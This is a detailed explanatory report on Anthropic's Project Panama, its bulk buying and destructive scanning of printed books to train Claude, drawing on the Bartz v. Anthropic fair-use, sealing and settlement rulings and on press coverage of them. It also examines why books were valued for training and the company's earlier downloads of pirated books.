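# Project Panama: how Anthropic bought, cut up and scanned millions of books to train Claude

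## What Project Panama was and how it came to light

Project Panama was Anthropic's internal name for its programme of buying, cutting up and scanning printed books. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes Claude, an AI system that answers questions and writes text. In 2024 it began buying books in bulk, many of them second-hand, and it acquired millions. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages, scanned them and threw the paper away, a method called destructive scanning. Each book became a digital file of page images with machine-readable text. The files went into what a federal judge later called a "central library", a permanent store of digital books from which Anthropic's engineers chose texts to train the models behind Claude.

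The public knows about the project because three authors sued Anthropic. Most of the basic facts are in *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on how much of Anthropic's copying was lawful. His findings complicate the usual summary that Anthropic scanned the books to train Claude. He gave the example of two models whose training data included different subsets of the scanned books, each only a fraction of the total. Anthropic kept the other books as well, and planned to "store everything forever", whether or not it used a given book for training.

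The first page of Alsup's fair-use order, dated 23 June 2025, said that Anthropic bought print books, "tore off the bindings, scanned every page" and stored the results. The programmer Simon Willison discussed the purchase and scanning of millions of print books on his blog the next day. Many later accounts nevertheless date the disclosure to 2026. Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026), for instance, credited "recently unsealed court documents" with revealing how Anthropic had bought, scanned and destroyed books. Two objectors to the later settlement complained that some filings had stayed under seal until January 2026. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the court answered that the fair-use order and two other rulings had been on its website and gave authors ample facts to make a decision. The papers unsealed in January 2026 added the project's name, more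 about the company's motives, and its wish to keep the work quiet.

In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case with a class of people and companies that hold rights in books it had downloaded from two pirate collections. *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, makes the other mistake, which is to treat this money as payment for the books Anthropic shredded. The authors had also proposed a class for books that Anthropic bought, scanned and used in training, but Alsup ruled for Anthropic on the scanning and the training, and the class he later certified covers only downloads. He listed four novels by Andrea Bartz, one of the three authors, among the books Anthropic bought and scanned, but only two of them among the pirated ones. If those lists are complete, she has no claim on the fund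 for a novel such as *The Spare Room*, which is only on the scanned list.

### The parties

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Among them were Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. By the time of Alsup's order, it had released seven more versions, and the service was bringing in more than a billion dollars a year.

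Three professional writers brought the suit. Bartz is a novelist and journalist. Charles Graeber writes non-fiction, including *The Good Nurse*, about a murderer in the medical profession, and a book on cancer immunotherapy. Kirk Wallace Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief*, about a natural history heist, and two other works of non-fiction. Companies that Bartz and Johnson had set up to market their books later joined the suit. Anthropic had bought and scanned all nine books at issue, and had also downloaded pirated copies of at least two by each author. It had not asked any of the three writers for permission.

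### Training, tokens and shadow libraries

Claude is a large language model, a very large set of mathematical functions that produces text by predicting what comes next. *Class Action Complaint* (Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, 2024), the document that opened the case, is partisan, but its description of how such a model learns is standard. Software first breaks the training text into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and turns each one into a number the model can process. The model then receives a passage with the continuation missing and predicts the missing part. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal values to make the same error less likely. After millions or billions of rounds, a model trained on enough examples of "once upon a time" will rate "time" as far more likely than "Tuesday" to follow "once upon a". The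 same process gives the model grammar, style and a good deal of factual content. A later stage, fine-tuning, uses smaller datasets and more human supervision to train the model to answer questions.

A company cannot train a model on a book without copying it, whereas a person can read the book without making a copy, and so without doing anything that copyright law regulates. Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from the central library into a training set, removed things like page numbers from the copy, converted it to tokens, and then copied the tokens repeatedly during training. Anthropic conceded that it could not practically estimate the number of copies.

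Before it bought printed books in bulk, Anthropic downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are websites or file collections that share copyrighted books without permission. Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded a collection of 196,640 books called Books3 in early 2021, and at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, that June. In July 2022 the company added at least two million copies from the Pirate Library Mirror, or PiLiMi. Its central library held both these files and scans of the printed books, which partly explains why people confuse the lawful purchases with the piracy.

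### What the law leaves to the author and what to the buyer

This case involved three of the exclusive rights that US copyright law gives copyright owners: the rights to reproduce a work, to prepare derivative works such as translations and films, and to distribute copies. A person who buys a book acquires none of these rights. But under the first-sale doctrine, which second-hand bookshops depend on, the owner of a lawful copy may resell, lend or destroy it without asking the author.

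The first-sale doctrine covers what a buyer does with the physical book. It allowed Anthropic to cut up the books it bought and recycle the pages, and authors could not have objected on copyright grounds. It did not allow Anthropic to scan the pages, because a scan is a reproduction, and the copyright owner keeps the reproduction right however many times the book is resold. Landymore therefore overstated the doctrine in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, an article for the technology site Futurism, by describing it as letting buyers do what they want with their purchase. The destruction has upset people most, but it was easier to justify legally than the scanning, which needed a separate justification.

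Anthropic looked for it in fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. Congress set out four factors for a judge to consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with stronger protection for fiction than for factual writing, and for unpublished than for published work;
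3. how much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that portion is in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. A transformative use is more likely to be fair. Judges do not add up the factors like a score, and when a copier has used a work in more than one way, they must consider each use separately. This mattered in Anthropic's case, where Alsup treated training, scanning purchased books and keeping pirated ones as different uses and found the first two fair and the third not. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* records the outcome as a "Mixed Result".

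### From the lawsuit to the headlines

Bartz, Graeber and Johnson filed their complaint on 19 August 2024. *Anthropic accused of seeking to profit* (O'Brien, 2024), an Associated Press article, reported that this was the first case writers had brought against Anthropic, though authors had been suing OpenAI for more than a year. The plaintiffs accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books and copying them again, without a licence, to train Claude. Readers typically buy their books, they wrote, but Anthropic "did not even take that basic and insufficient step". They apparently did not know that six months earlier Anthropic had hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world".

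The scanning seems to have come to light through discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must give the other evidence. Anthropic handed over more than 80,000 documents, and the two sides took 20 depositions in total. Alsup's account of the bulk purchases comes largely from Turvey's deposition and from emails about buying books.

Anthropic then asked for a ruling on fair use before Alsup had decided whether the authors could represent a class, and he issued one on 23 June 2025. On 17 July he certified the class of rightsholders in the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, which exposed the company to a jury trial on 1 December over a very large number of books. The parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) records that they signed a binding term sheet shortly before midnight on 25 August 2025 and announced the settlement the next day, and that Alsup gave it preliminary approval on 25 September.

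A trial would probably have made many of the internal documents public. Without one, their release depended on how the court ruled on a backlog of requests to keep them secret, and the case was about to change judges. In the court's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025), dated 23 December, Alsup wrote that he would take inactive status within days. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín inherited the case and ruled on the backlog on 15 January 2026, in the court's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026). Most of the 21-page order is a table of her rulings on proposed redactions, the passages a party wants to black out before the rest of a document becomes public. She allowed many and refused many others. Where she refused, the lawyers had until noon on 21 January to file the papers openly. The table lists an exhibit titled "Panama Partnership", so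 the project's name was on the public docket before any newspaper printed it.

The Washington Post published the first report on the newly opened papers on 27 January 2026. A day later Hershberger (2026), in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book*, covered the story in the book-trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. She repeated the now widely quoted description of the project from an Anthropic planning document: "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". Other follow-ups took their facts from the Post and introduced small errors. Landymore misdated the June fair-use ruling to August. Lit Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* presented the project as exploiting a loophole that the ruling had created, but Anthropic had bought and scanned the books before Alsup ruled, and so had taken a legal risk, if perhaps a well-judged one.

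Coverage picked up again in the summer. The OECD entry dates from 28 July 2026, and articles from China, Morocco, Europe and the United States appeared within three weeks. Huxiu's *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026; roughly, "Reborn as a consumable at Anthropic") is narrated by a second-hand novel on its way to the cutting machine, but it is more careful than most articles about how few of the scanned books went into training. Le360's *Project Panama* (2026), from Morocco, called the filings "newly unsealed" more than six months after the deadline for releasing them, though it correctly linked the settlement to the pirated books.

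By August the emphasis had shifted from corporate secrecy to the loss of the books. In *Burning the Past to Build the Future*, an essay for the Washington Monthly, Gonzales (2026) presented Anthropic as devouring old books for the human writing that its own technology was making harder to find. Greenbaum's (2026) headline, *AI Companies Are Buying Rare Books Only To Destroy Them*, referred to rare books, but Alsup had described bulk orders from distributors and retailers, often for used copies, and did not mention rarity.

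The final approval of the settlement on 20 July 2026, eight days before the OECD entry, probably prompted the revival, which no new release of documents explains. Huxiu's summary even dates the settlement itself to July 2026, although the parties had signed it eleven months earlier.

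## What the court unsealed and what it kept hidden

Papers filed in a US court are open to the public unless a judge agrees to seal them. In a lawsuit like this one, that rule can expose documents neither side would have published, because lawyers attach material from discovery to their motions. The two sides usually have a protective order, which lets them mark documents as confidential when they exchange them. But that order doesn't justify keeping a document secret once it is filed with the court, so the party that wants to hide something has to persuade the judge, passage by passage.

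Martínez-Olguín's January 2026 sealing order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California begins by summarising the test set by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A judge may seal a document that is more than tangentially related to the merits (the substance of the dispute) only for "compelling reasons". For other documents, "good cause" is enough. A compelling reason can be protecting a trade secret or business information that rivals could exploit, particularly where the public has little interest in the information. A vague prediction of harm is not a compelling reason. The party seeking to seal material must list each passage, name the interest at stake and the injury it expects, and explain why a smaller redaction would not do.

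None of this is specific to AI companies. In an unrelated suit in the same court against a company called Music Together, Alsup started from the same principle, that the public is entitled to know whom the courts are helping. In his *Order re Motion to Seal*, he refused to hide parts of an attachment to motions that the defendant had already withdrawn.

Neither side in the Anthropic case kept to the sealing rules at first. Martínez-Olguín wrote of an "epidemic of oversealing". On 16 April 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked to redact parts of the transcript of a hearing held three weeks earlier. The company also wanted to hide the names of datasets it had used to train Claude, according to *At hearing for class certification, Judge Alsup rejects all Anthropic's sealing motions* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright cases. At the class certification hearing in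 May, Alsup said he would deny every sealing motion unless the parties returned by noon on 22 May with requests "dramatically paring down" the old ones. He told them to mark the old and new redactions in different colours, which would show how much they had given up. Martínez-Olguín inherited these narrower requests.

### Digits hidden, units public

She was ruling on requests for secrecy, so "denied" in her table means a passage became public and "granted" means it stayed redacted. A grant covers only the marked passages, and the rest of the exhibit can be readable. For instance, the redactions she granted in a set of emails about buying books hid little more than parts of email addresses.

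The judge had the most work to do on numbers. Anthropic asked to hide how many words its models had used, a figure stated in its opening brief on fair use. She refused because the number was out of date and its scale mattered to the analysis, writing, "Is this 10? Is this 10 gazillion?" She released old figures for computing costs and users on similar grounds. Where the brief gave the volume of books and of spending, she kept the digits hidden but made the unit, a word such as "million", public. A reader can tell that such a figure was in the millions, but not whether it was two million or nine million.

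She showed the units because Anthropic's defence rested partly on market failure, the argument that no workable market could have supplied licences on the scale it needed. Nobody can judge that argument without a rough idea of the scale.

In the authors' opposing brief, she hid only the first digit of each number in a passage relevant to how many of the purchased books Anthropic went on to use. If a figure were 4,200,000 (an invented example), the public version would show everything except the 4. Readers can tell each number's order of magnitude but can estimate the proportion of books used only very roughly, because two seven-digit figures with their first digits hidden could be almost equal or differ nearly tenfold. Later in the brief, she refused to hide the share of tokens sampled for training that came from scanned books. The brief already gave the share from pirated books, and she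 thought both were important context.

The court treated the authors' earnings in much the same way. Their publishing contracts and film options, including Bartz's agreements with Netflix for *We Were Never Here*, had to show the currency and the order of magnitude, but the leading digits stayed redacted.

### Sworn statements and expert reports

Turvey ran the project, so his declaration, a written statement for the court, should be one of the best sources on it. In eight paragraphs he described how many tokens Anthropic was seeking and how many books it would need to get them. Martínez-Olguín made the units public but kept the digits sealed. In another eight paragraphs he gave the volumes and prices of books that Anthropic might buy or license from particular sources. She approved all the redactions to those, partly because the details included other companies' confidential information.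 She also approved the redactions to his deposition, though Alsup had already quoted several of its more useful lines.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who gave evidence as both an employee and an expert, included a chart of the training corpus for Claude 1. The court released the column showing percentages of unique tokens, along with the labels "Books" and "Academic", and let Anthropic hide everything else it had marked in the chart. The released figures give some idea of how much books contributed to that model, but they can't be used to measure Project Panama's contribution, because Anthropic first released Claude almost a year before it hired Turvey.

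She generally released rough figures from the expert reports and kept detailed ones sealed. Steven Peterson, an economic expert for Anthropic, had estimated what the company would be willing to pay for a book. She released his general numbers but not the calculations behind them. The authors' expert James Malackowski had given a range for what Anthropic might invest in books, which she sealed because it was forward-looking and so less likely to be out of date. Ben Zhao, their technical expert, had counted the books in specific datasets. She kept those counts sealed but refused to redact his quotation from an employee who thought books were better than web content.

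### Memos, messages and emails

She was less patient with Anthropic's redactions to its internal papers. The company had blacked out much of a planning document called "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025", including what she considered platitudes already in the briefs. Anthropic had had two chances to narrow its redactions, she wrote, and "it blew them both". In the notes of monthly meetings about data and finance, it had redacted the treatment of books as a capital asset in one place but not in another. She was more suspicious of the redactions to an ablation study, an experiment that tests how a model changes when its developers alter part of the training data. She thought some of them seemed intended to obscure a point about whether the copying was wilful.

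The exhibits closest to the buying and scanning came out unevenly:

| Exhibit | What the judge made public | What she let Anthropic hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025" | The words | All numbers |
| Notes of monthly data and finance meetings | The words | Digits |
| Minutes of a content acquisition meeting | Subject areas and formats of books | Everything else the company had marked |
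| Stock list from "BWB", probably the used-book seller Better World Books | The words | Digits and parts of web and email addresses |
| Book scanning proposal naming Datamation | What Anthropic was seeking, and a column of quantities | Prices and the other marked details |
| Scanning worksheet | Nothing further | All marked passages |
| Purchase agreement | Nothing further | All marked passages |
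| "Panama Partnership" | Nothing further | All marked passages |

For the purchase agreement, "Panama Partnership" and an email about public-relations risk, she simply adopted the reasons in Anthropic's motion, so her order doesn't indicate what the redacted text contains.

Many of the chat messages contained file paths, the strings of folder names that show where a file sits on a computer. In two threads, the judge let Anthropic hide each path up to the third slash but ordered the rest published, because the later folder names were relevant to the merits of the case. She also released a comment about "dumping" pirated book files "by tonight". In an email listed under the name Amodei, she unsealed the text after the word "buying" because she judged it closely related to the merits and too old to help a competitor. In one of Turvey's emails, she kept only the numbers and addresses hidden.

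She told the lawyers to reattach the newly public papers to the submissions they came from, rather than file them all at once, so that class members would have "some shot at ever finding and reading them".

### Where the main claims come from

Both sides agree that Anthropic bought, scanned and discarded the books. In his fair-use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup added that the company had spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of print books. These are the safest statements about the project. Some of his other findings need more care because he made them on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Anthropic had asked for that ruling and bore the burden of proof, so he resolved doubtful inferences in the authors' favour and counted gaps in the record against the company.

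Of Alsup's findings, Anthropic most plainly rejects the one that it kept a permanent, general-purpose library. In August 2026, answering a later suit by the author Daniel Gilbert, the company called that view "erroneous", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026). Anthropic was defending itself in a lawsuit, and its internal plan to keep every book is strong evidence against its denial, but no jury ever tested Alsup's finding.

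Anthropic's own papers are better evidence of what it intended than of what it achieved. The April 2024 memo describes an ambition to scan all the books in the world. A memo from October 2024 comes closer to recording a result. Snopes' *Are AI companies scanning and destroying millions of books, including rare titles?* reported that this memo showed Anthropic had already purchased millions of books, with the digits blacked out but the "M" for million left visible. Greenbaum took it to mean that Anthropic had already scanned millions. Snopes' narrower reading is safer, because a company that buys in bulk can own many books it hasn't yet scanned.

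The best-known range, 500,000 to two million books, comes from the scanning proposal. Lit Hub, citing the proposal, wrote that Anthropic "hired" a vendor to convert that many in six months. The proposal shows the volume Anthropic had in mind, with the fourfold range one would expect of a plan, but not how many books the vendor processed. ISBNdb, a book-database company, also gave the figure of two million on a page about Anthropic's destruction of books, but that page isn't reliable evidence of how many were scanned either. Snopes found that ISBNdb had since deleted it. The company said the page was a test of market interest and that it had never bought or scanned a book itself.

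The authors argued that a trained model holds compressed copies of the books it learned from. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic on training, so his order does not prove it. The authors had some support from an internal Anthropic document, whose writer remarked that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT".

The claim that Anthropic destroyed rare books rests mostly on inference. In an email exchange that began on 27 August 2024, Turvey agreed with Wonder Book, a bulk bookseller, that "less common books" were a great place to start. Snopes found no definition of the phrase in hundreds of pages of documents. In a 211-page file about the process, it found a link to a book-trade category called "Antiques and Collectibles", but could not tell whether this meant old books or books about antiques. Books about antiques is much more likely, since the trade uses such categories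 to sort books by subject.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Snopes that the company did not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books, and distinguished valuable, collectible books from hard-to-find ones, such as professional and reference works. In its August newsletter, Snopes (2026) observed that this definition still allows for many scarce books, because a book can be scarce without being a collector's item. The documents therefore support the description "hard to find" reasonably well, but not the OECD entry's unqualified statement that the destroyed books included rare works.

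### What remains unknown

The public record does not give the exact number of books Anthropic bought or scanned. Alsup's "millions" implies at least two million purchases but sets no upper limit. Nobody can calculate the total cost from the public record either, because the detailed prices and volumes are sealed, and "many millions of dollars" could mean $20 million or several hundred million.

There is also no public list of the scanned titles. Alsup named the three plaintiffs' nine books, and Anthropic said in its answer to Gilbert that it had also bought a print copy of his book in a bulk purchase. Other authors have no comparable way to check whether their books were scanned.

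The largest gap in the public record is which books Anthropic used to train which model. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the make-up of various data mixes, then demanded it back in April 2025. Alsup complained that the company knew more about its copying than it had put into the record, and the dispute over the spreadsheet was still pending when he ruled on fair use. Martínez-Olguín kept the remaining papers from the discovery disputes under seal. She left herself free to reconsider if the settlement fell apart, but that became much less likely after the settlement received final approval.

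## Why Anthropic wanted printed books

When Anthropic hired Turvey in February 2024, its central library already held more than seven million pirated copies of books, so a wish to train on books can't by itself explain Project Panama. Anthropic had reasons for preferring books to other text and separate reasons for buying them on paper, and commentators often confuse the two. A model can learn as much about prose from a pirated file of a novel as from a scan of the same novel, yet Bruggeman (2026), in *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?*, described the project as a quest for better data to help AI learn to write well.

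### What Anthropic expected from books

Anthropic's leaders viewed books as "essential" to training, according to Landymore, citing the Washington Post. One co-founder thought books would teach a model "how to write well", whereas web text would leave it mimicking "low quality internet speak". A model gets best at continuing the kinds of text it has seen most, and much of the web is casual or careless writing. But the co-founder was stating an expectation, not a test result, and fine-tuning can also change how a model writes.

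In his fair-use order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup found that Anthropic came to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly for its mixes of training data. Customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as these authors. He quoted an internal document on "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of". The finding helped the plaintiffs because copyright protects a writer's expression, not the facts in a book. Alsup accepted their view of the evidence for the purposes of his ruling, and at a trial Anthropic could have argued that it wanted the books at least as much for their information.

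The authors' opposing brief quoted two more specific claims, that "fiction books improve prose" and that "math/science books improve coding". Anthropic had left the first public and tried to redact the second, which Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California released in her sealing order. The claim about coding probably mattered more to the business, since Anthropic had found that consumers most often used Claude for writing code and for other work tasks. It is also less obvious, because most mathematics textbooks contain little code. One guess is that their worked solutions give a model practice in following a long argument step by step. Neither quotation comes with a measurement of the effect.

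People at Anthropic other than engineers also preferred books. Martínez-Olguín unsealed a bullet point headed "Data quality" in one of the company's financial forecasts for the same reason that she unsealed an employee's remark that books were better than web content. Anthropic's engineers also ran experiments comparing the results of training on more, fewer and different books, including subsets of both the pirated and the scanned collections. The judge unsealed some of the text of one such study, "Books Data Exploration", but sealed its graphs.

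At least one employee was less impressed, saying of a write-up on books data, "I'm not sure there's anything actionable here." The judge quoted the line when she refused to redact the document. One remark about one write-up doesn't outweigh the other evidence, but the authors' lawyers naturally chose the most enthusiastic passages for their briefs.

Alsup also found that Anthropic "became convinced" that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. To improve its model, the company could instead have paid staff writers to produce good examples, had engineers rewrite bad ones, or spent more on electricity for extra rounds of training. He accepted that Anthropic could have managed without any books, but at a higher cost.

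In its March 2025 motion for summary judgment, Anthropic (2025) described books as only a small part of a corpus that included scientific papers, computer code and far larger amounts of web text. This helped its argument that no market in book licences could have met its needs, while a larger role for books helped the authors suing it. The two accounts can both be true if books made up little of the corpus but were more useful per token than the rest. According to the motion, a model needs long documents as well as short ones, which may be one reason books were more useful. A book's last page may refer to something in its first chapter, and few web pages are long enough to contain a connection like that.

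### What outside research shows

Outside researchers have had trouble testing any of this because Books3, the best-known collection of modern books for training, disappeared from its public download sites after allegations of copyright infringement. *Stacked from One* (2026) is mainly about extending a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. But an appendix directly compares results with and without Books3 in the text used for continued pretraining, a further round of general training of an existing model.

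They measured perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens. They tested the models on scientific papers, mathematical writing and a set of old books called PG19, in passages of about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Models trained without Books3 did worse, which matched an earlier result by Yen and colleagues (2024). The researchers suspected that the books helped because expert writers had organised them well and they contained less junk than other sources.

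Books are much harder to predict, judging by the baseline scores. At about 4,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 2.60 on the papers, 2.28 on the mathematics and 6.49 on the old books, with higher scores meaning worse predictions.

This is decent evidence that books help a model predict text, but weaker evidence for what Anthropic's staff believed. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model writes well or produces working code. One of the three test sets consists of books, so training on books should help there. Removing Books3 also removes many long documents, which matter in a study of long contexts, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of good writing from the benefit of length. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to a model the size of Claude.

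Researchers can now get old books lawfully and in bulk. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections, made from volumes that Google had scanned. Microsoft and OpenAI funded the work through unrestricted gifts, so Anthropic was not the only AI developer that thought library books were worth paying for. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI chatbots need more books to learn from*, Greg Leppert, who helped lead the release, says that a collection steeped in nineteenth-century thought could be "immensely critical" to building AI agents that plan and reason. Leppert has a stake in the dataset, and releasing it doesn't test his prediction. The collection is also too old to include modern science textbooks, the books one would most expect to help with coding.

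### Putting a price on tokens

Anthropic tried to estimate the monetary value of text. The exhibits listed in a sealing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California include a document called "Valuing Tokens" and a financial model for valuing tokens from different sources. "Valuing Tokens" used a trillion tokens as the base for its calculations. It included an estimate of how many tokens the company's corpus would contain by a later date, and mentioned a "soft value" and a "flywheel", business jargon for a gain that leads to further gains. Martínez-Olguín released those words but sealed most of the numbers, which she called back-of-the-envelope calculations.

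She sealed figures in the financial model because they would have revealed how much each source affected the performance of Anthropic's models. Her reason suggests that Anthropic estimated how much a batch of text would improve a model, put a price on the improvement, and compared sources on that basis, though it doesn't reveal the formula.

A company can value an improvement to a model by what it would cost to get the same improvement another way. Zhao, the authors' technical expert, compared the benefit of using books with the extra computing needed for the same result, but the judge sealed his figure. Suppose that a set of books improves a model as much as $30 million of additional computing would (an invented number). A company training one model on the books should pay no more than $30 million for them. If it expects the same benefit for a second model, it can pay up to $60 million.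 Anthropic's plan to treat books as a capital asset fits this reasoning, because the company could keep the scans forever and spread their cost over many versions of Claude.

A value for a trillion tokens also implies a value for a book. Anthropic reported that an average word in its training data is about 1.3 tokens, so a 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, and a trillion tokens is about 7.7 million such books. If a trillion tokens of books were worth $100 million, Anthropic could afford $13 a book, including cutting and scanning. At $1 billion, it could afford $130. Both values are invented, but the experts in the case discussed similar calculations. Malackowski's report referred to a model of Anthropic's willingness to pay for books, based on a token count that the judge considered arbitrary.

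A flat price per token doesn't reflect how much each book adds to training. A model probably learns more from the first thousand chemistry textbooks than from the next thousand, and a scan adds very little if the company already has the same text. Anthropic's experiments with different selections of books would have helped it see when more books stopped being worth the money.

### How far two million books go

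Two million is the lowest number that fits Alsup's "millions" of purchased books, and it is also the top of the range in the scanning proposal. At 130,000 tokens a book, the sum is:

2,000,000 books × 130,000 tokens = 260 billion tokens

The result depends heavily on the assumed length of a book. In its argument about licensing, Anthropic assumed 100,000 tokens a book, which would lower the total to 200 billion. Volumes in the Harvard dataset are longer, averaging about 250,000 tokens (242 billion tokens from nearly a million volumes), but old library volumes in many languages are a poor guide to the length of second-hand American paperbacks.

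Either way, two million books contain roughly one to two times as much text as the whole Harvard release, which is still only a small part of what training a leading model requires. Anthropic put the requirement at "many trillions of words" in 2025, when its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That phrase covers a wide range, so the table shows three possible sizes.

| Assumed training corpus | Size in tokens | Share that 260 billion book tokens would supply |
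|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion words | 3.9 trillion | 6.7% |
| 10 trillion words | 13 trillion | 2% |
| 20 trillion words | 26 trillion | 1% |

These shares are for a model trained on all two million books. Alsup found that the two models he discussed each used only a fraction of the scanned collection, which would lower the shares. Training on the books more than once would raise them, and a company that thinks books are its best text has good reason to do that. Anthropic distinguishes "base" tokens, the text left after filtering and removing duplicates, from "sampled" tokens, which count a passage again each time the model trains on it. If engineers ran the books through training three times and everything else once, a 2% share of the base tokens would become nearly 6% of the sampled ones.

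If Anthropic's estimate is right, Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California greatly understated how much text it takes to train a model. Alsup wrote that training takes "billions of words" and that a company using only books would need millions of books. But at 100,000 words a book, one trillion words is ten million books, and ten trillion is a hundred million. If he was wrong, his error made books look like a possible replacement for the web, when in practice they could only supplement it.

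### Why paper and not e-books

The best-documented reason Anthropic bought printed books is that it didn't have to negotiate with rightsholders to do so. It had told Turvey to keep the legal and business "slog" to a minimum, and he let early licensing talks with publishers lapse. Anthropic later argued that even at the "wildly optimistic rate" of 1,000 licences a day, it would take more than 2.7 years to license a million books. Two million would take about five and a half years, while the scanning proposal was to convert up to that many in six months. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of scanning, because it assumes a separate deal for each book, and a publisher that holds the rights can license thousands of titles at once.

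Price was probably another reason, though the evidence is less direct. Alsup wrote that the books were "often" used, and the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case describes them as mostly used copies. Used copies are usually cheaper than new ones, and authors earn nothing from their sale. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* quotes Deven Desai, a professor at Georgia Tech, who said that books average about $20 and that Anthropic "should've just bought them" instead of pirating them. At that price, two million books would cost $40 million, or about $154 per million tokens.

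Anthropic seems to have spent roughly that much. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025) reported that the company had spent tens of millions of dollars compiling its dataset of scanned books. That is more precise than Alsup's "many millions." If most of the copies were second-hand and cost well under $20 each, either scanning accounted for much of the spending or Anthropic bought more than two million books.

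An e-book would have spared the company the cutting and scanning, but it comes with other difficulties:

| | Used print copy | E-book from a retailer |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Ownership of the copy | Usually a licence to read the file |
| Contract terms against copying | Rare | Common |
| Software locks | None | Common |
| Work needed to extract the text | Cutting, scanning and text recognition, which introduces some errors | Little, if the file is unlocked |
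| Payment to the author from the sale | None | Usually a royalty |
| Choice of titles | Includes books that never had a digital edition | Only books with a digital edition |

A company that copied millions of retail e-books would risk claims that it had broken the sellers' terms or bypassed their digital locks, on top of any claim for copyright infringement. A second-hand paperback usually comes with neither. This is a persuasive explanation for Anthropic's choice, but it is an inference from how the book trade works. None of the company's published statements or unsealed passages discussed here gives e-book terms as a reason for buying paper. The closest support comes from Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who assumed that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies than for print if the law had barred it from scanning. He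 heard no evidence on what the price would have been.

Another possible reason, also inferred, is that many older and specialised books have never come out as e-books, so a company that wants every book in the world has to get those from paper. Turvey agreed with Wonder Book that "less common books" were a good place to start, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a scarce book may also have an e-book edition. The explanation also wouldn't account for the whole project, because Anthropic bought and scanned recent books by Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, which were easy to find in digital form.

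Alsup allowed the scanning because digital copies save space and can be searched. Those reasons explain why a company that already owns a warehouse of books would want to scan them, but not why Anthropic chose paper in the first place, since e-books already have both advantages.

Anthropic may also have wanted a collection that its rivals didn't have. Anyone willing to break the law could download LibGen, but nobody else had Anthropic's scans. In the discovery dispute that ChatGPT Is Eating the World covered, the company called its dataset a "proprietary composition of books" that it had sourced and scanned itself. It was resisting a demand to hand over the data, so it had reason to stress how special the collection was. The motive is still plausible, because tens of millions of dollars is a lot to spend on something a competitor could easily copy.

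The explanation that became popular in the summer of 2026 is that older books contain no AI-written text. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, web pages and new books have increasingly included text written by language models, and a model trained on that text can pick up its errors and mannerisms. Gonzalez wrote in the Washington Monthly of a premium on books published before 2022. His main evidence was the sales page where ISBNdb promised "pre-LLM" books, free of AI text and of "data poisoning" (content planted to sabotage a model). The page shows what one would-be supplier thought AI companies might pay for, but Gonzalez cited nothing from Anthropic about avoiding AI text.

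The argument also explains a preference for old books better than a preference for paper, because the e-book of a 2010 novel is as free of AI writing as the paperback. And Anthropic does not seem to have applied a strict cut-off date, since one of the novels it bought and scanned, Bartz's *The Spare Room*, came out in 2023.

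## How Anthropic moved from pirated files to bulk buying

Anthropic paid for none of the books in its first collection. Alsup found in his fair-use order for the Northern District of California that, from the start, the company had many places to buy books but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei called, in an email, the "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup didn't date the email, and he cited it again when describing the instructions Anthropic later gave Turvey, so it is better evidence of a general dislike of negotiation than of Amodei's thinking in early 2021.

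### Three downloads

The first collection, Books3, was ready for bulk download. Its maker had already extracted the text of 196,640 books and paired each one with a filename. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup wrote that Mann took the books in early 2021 to avoid the trouble of paying for them, hoping they might be useful for training models or for something else.

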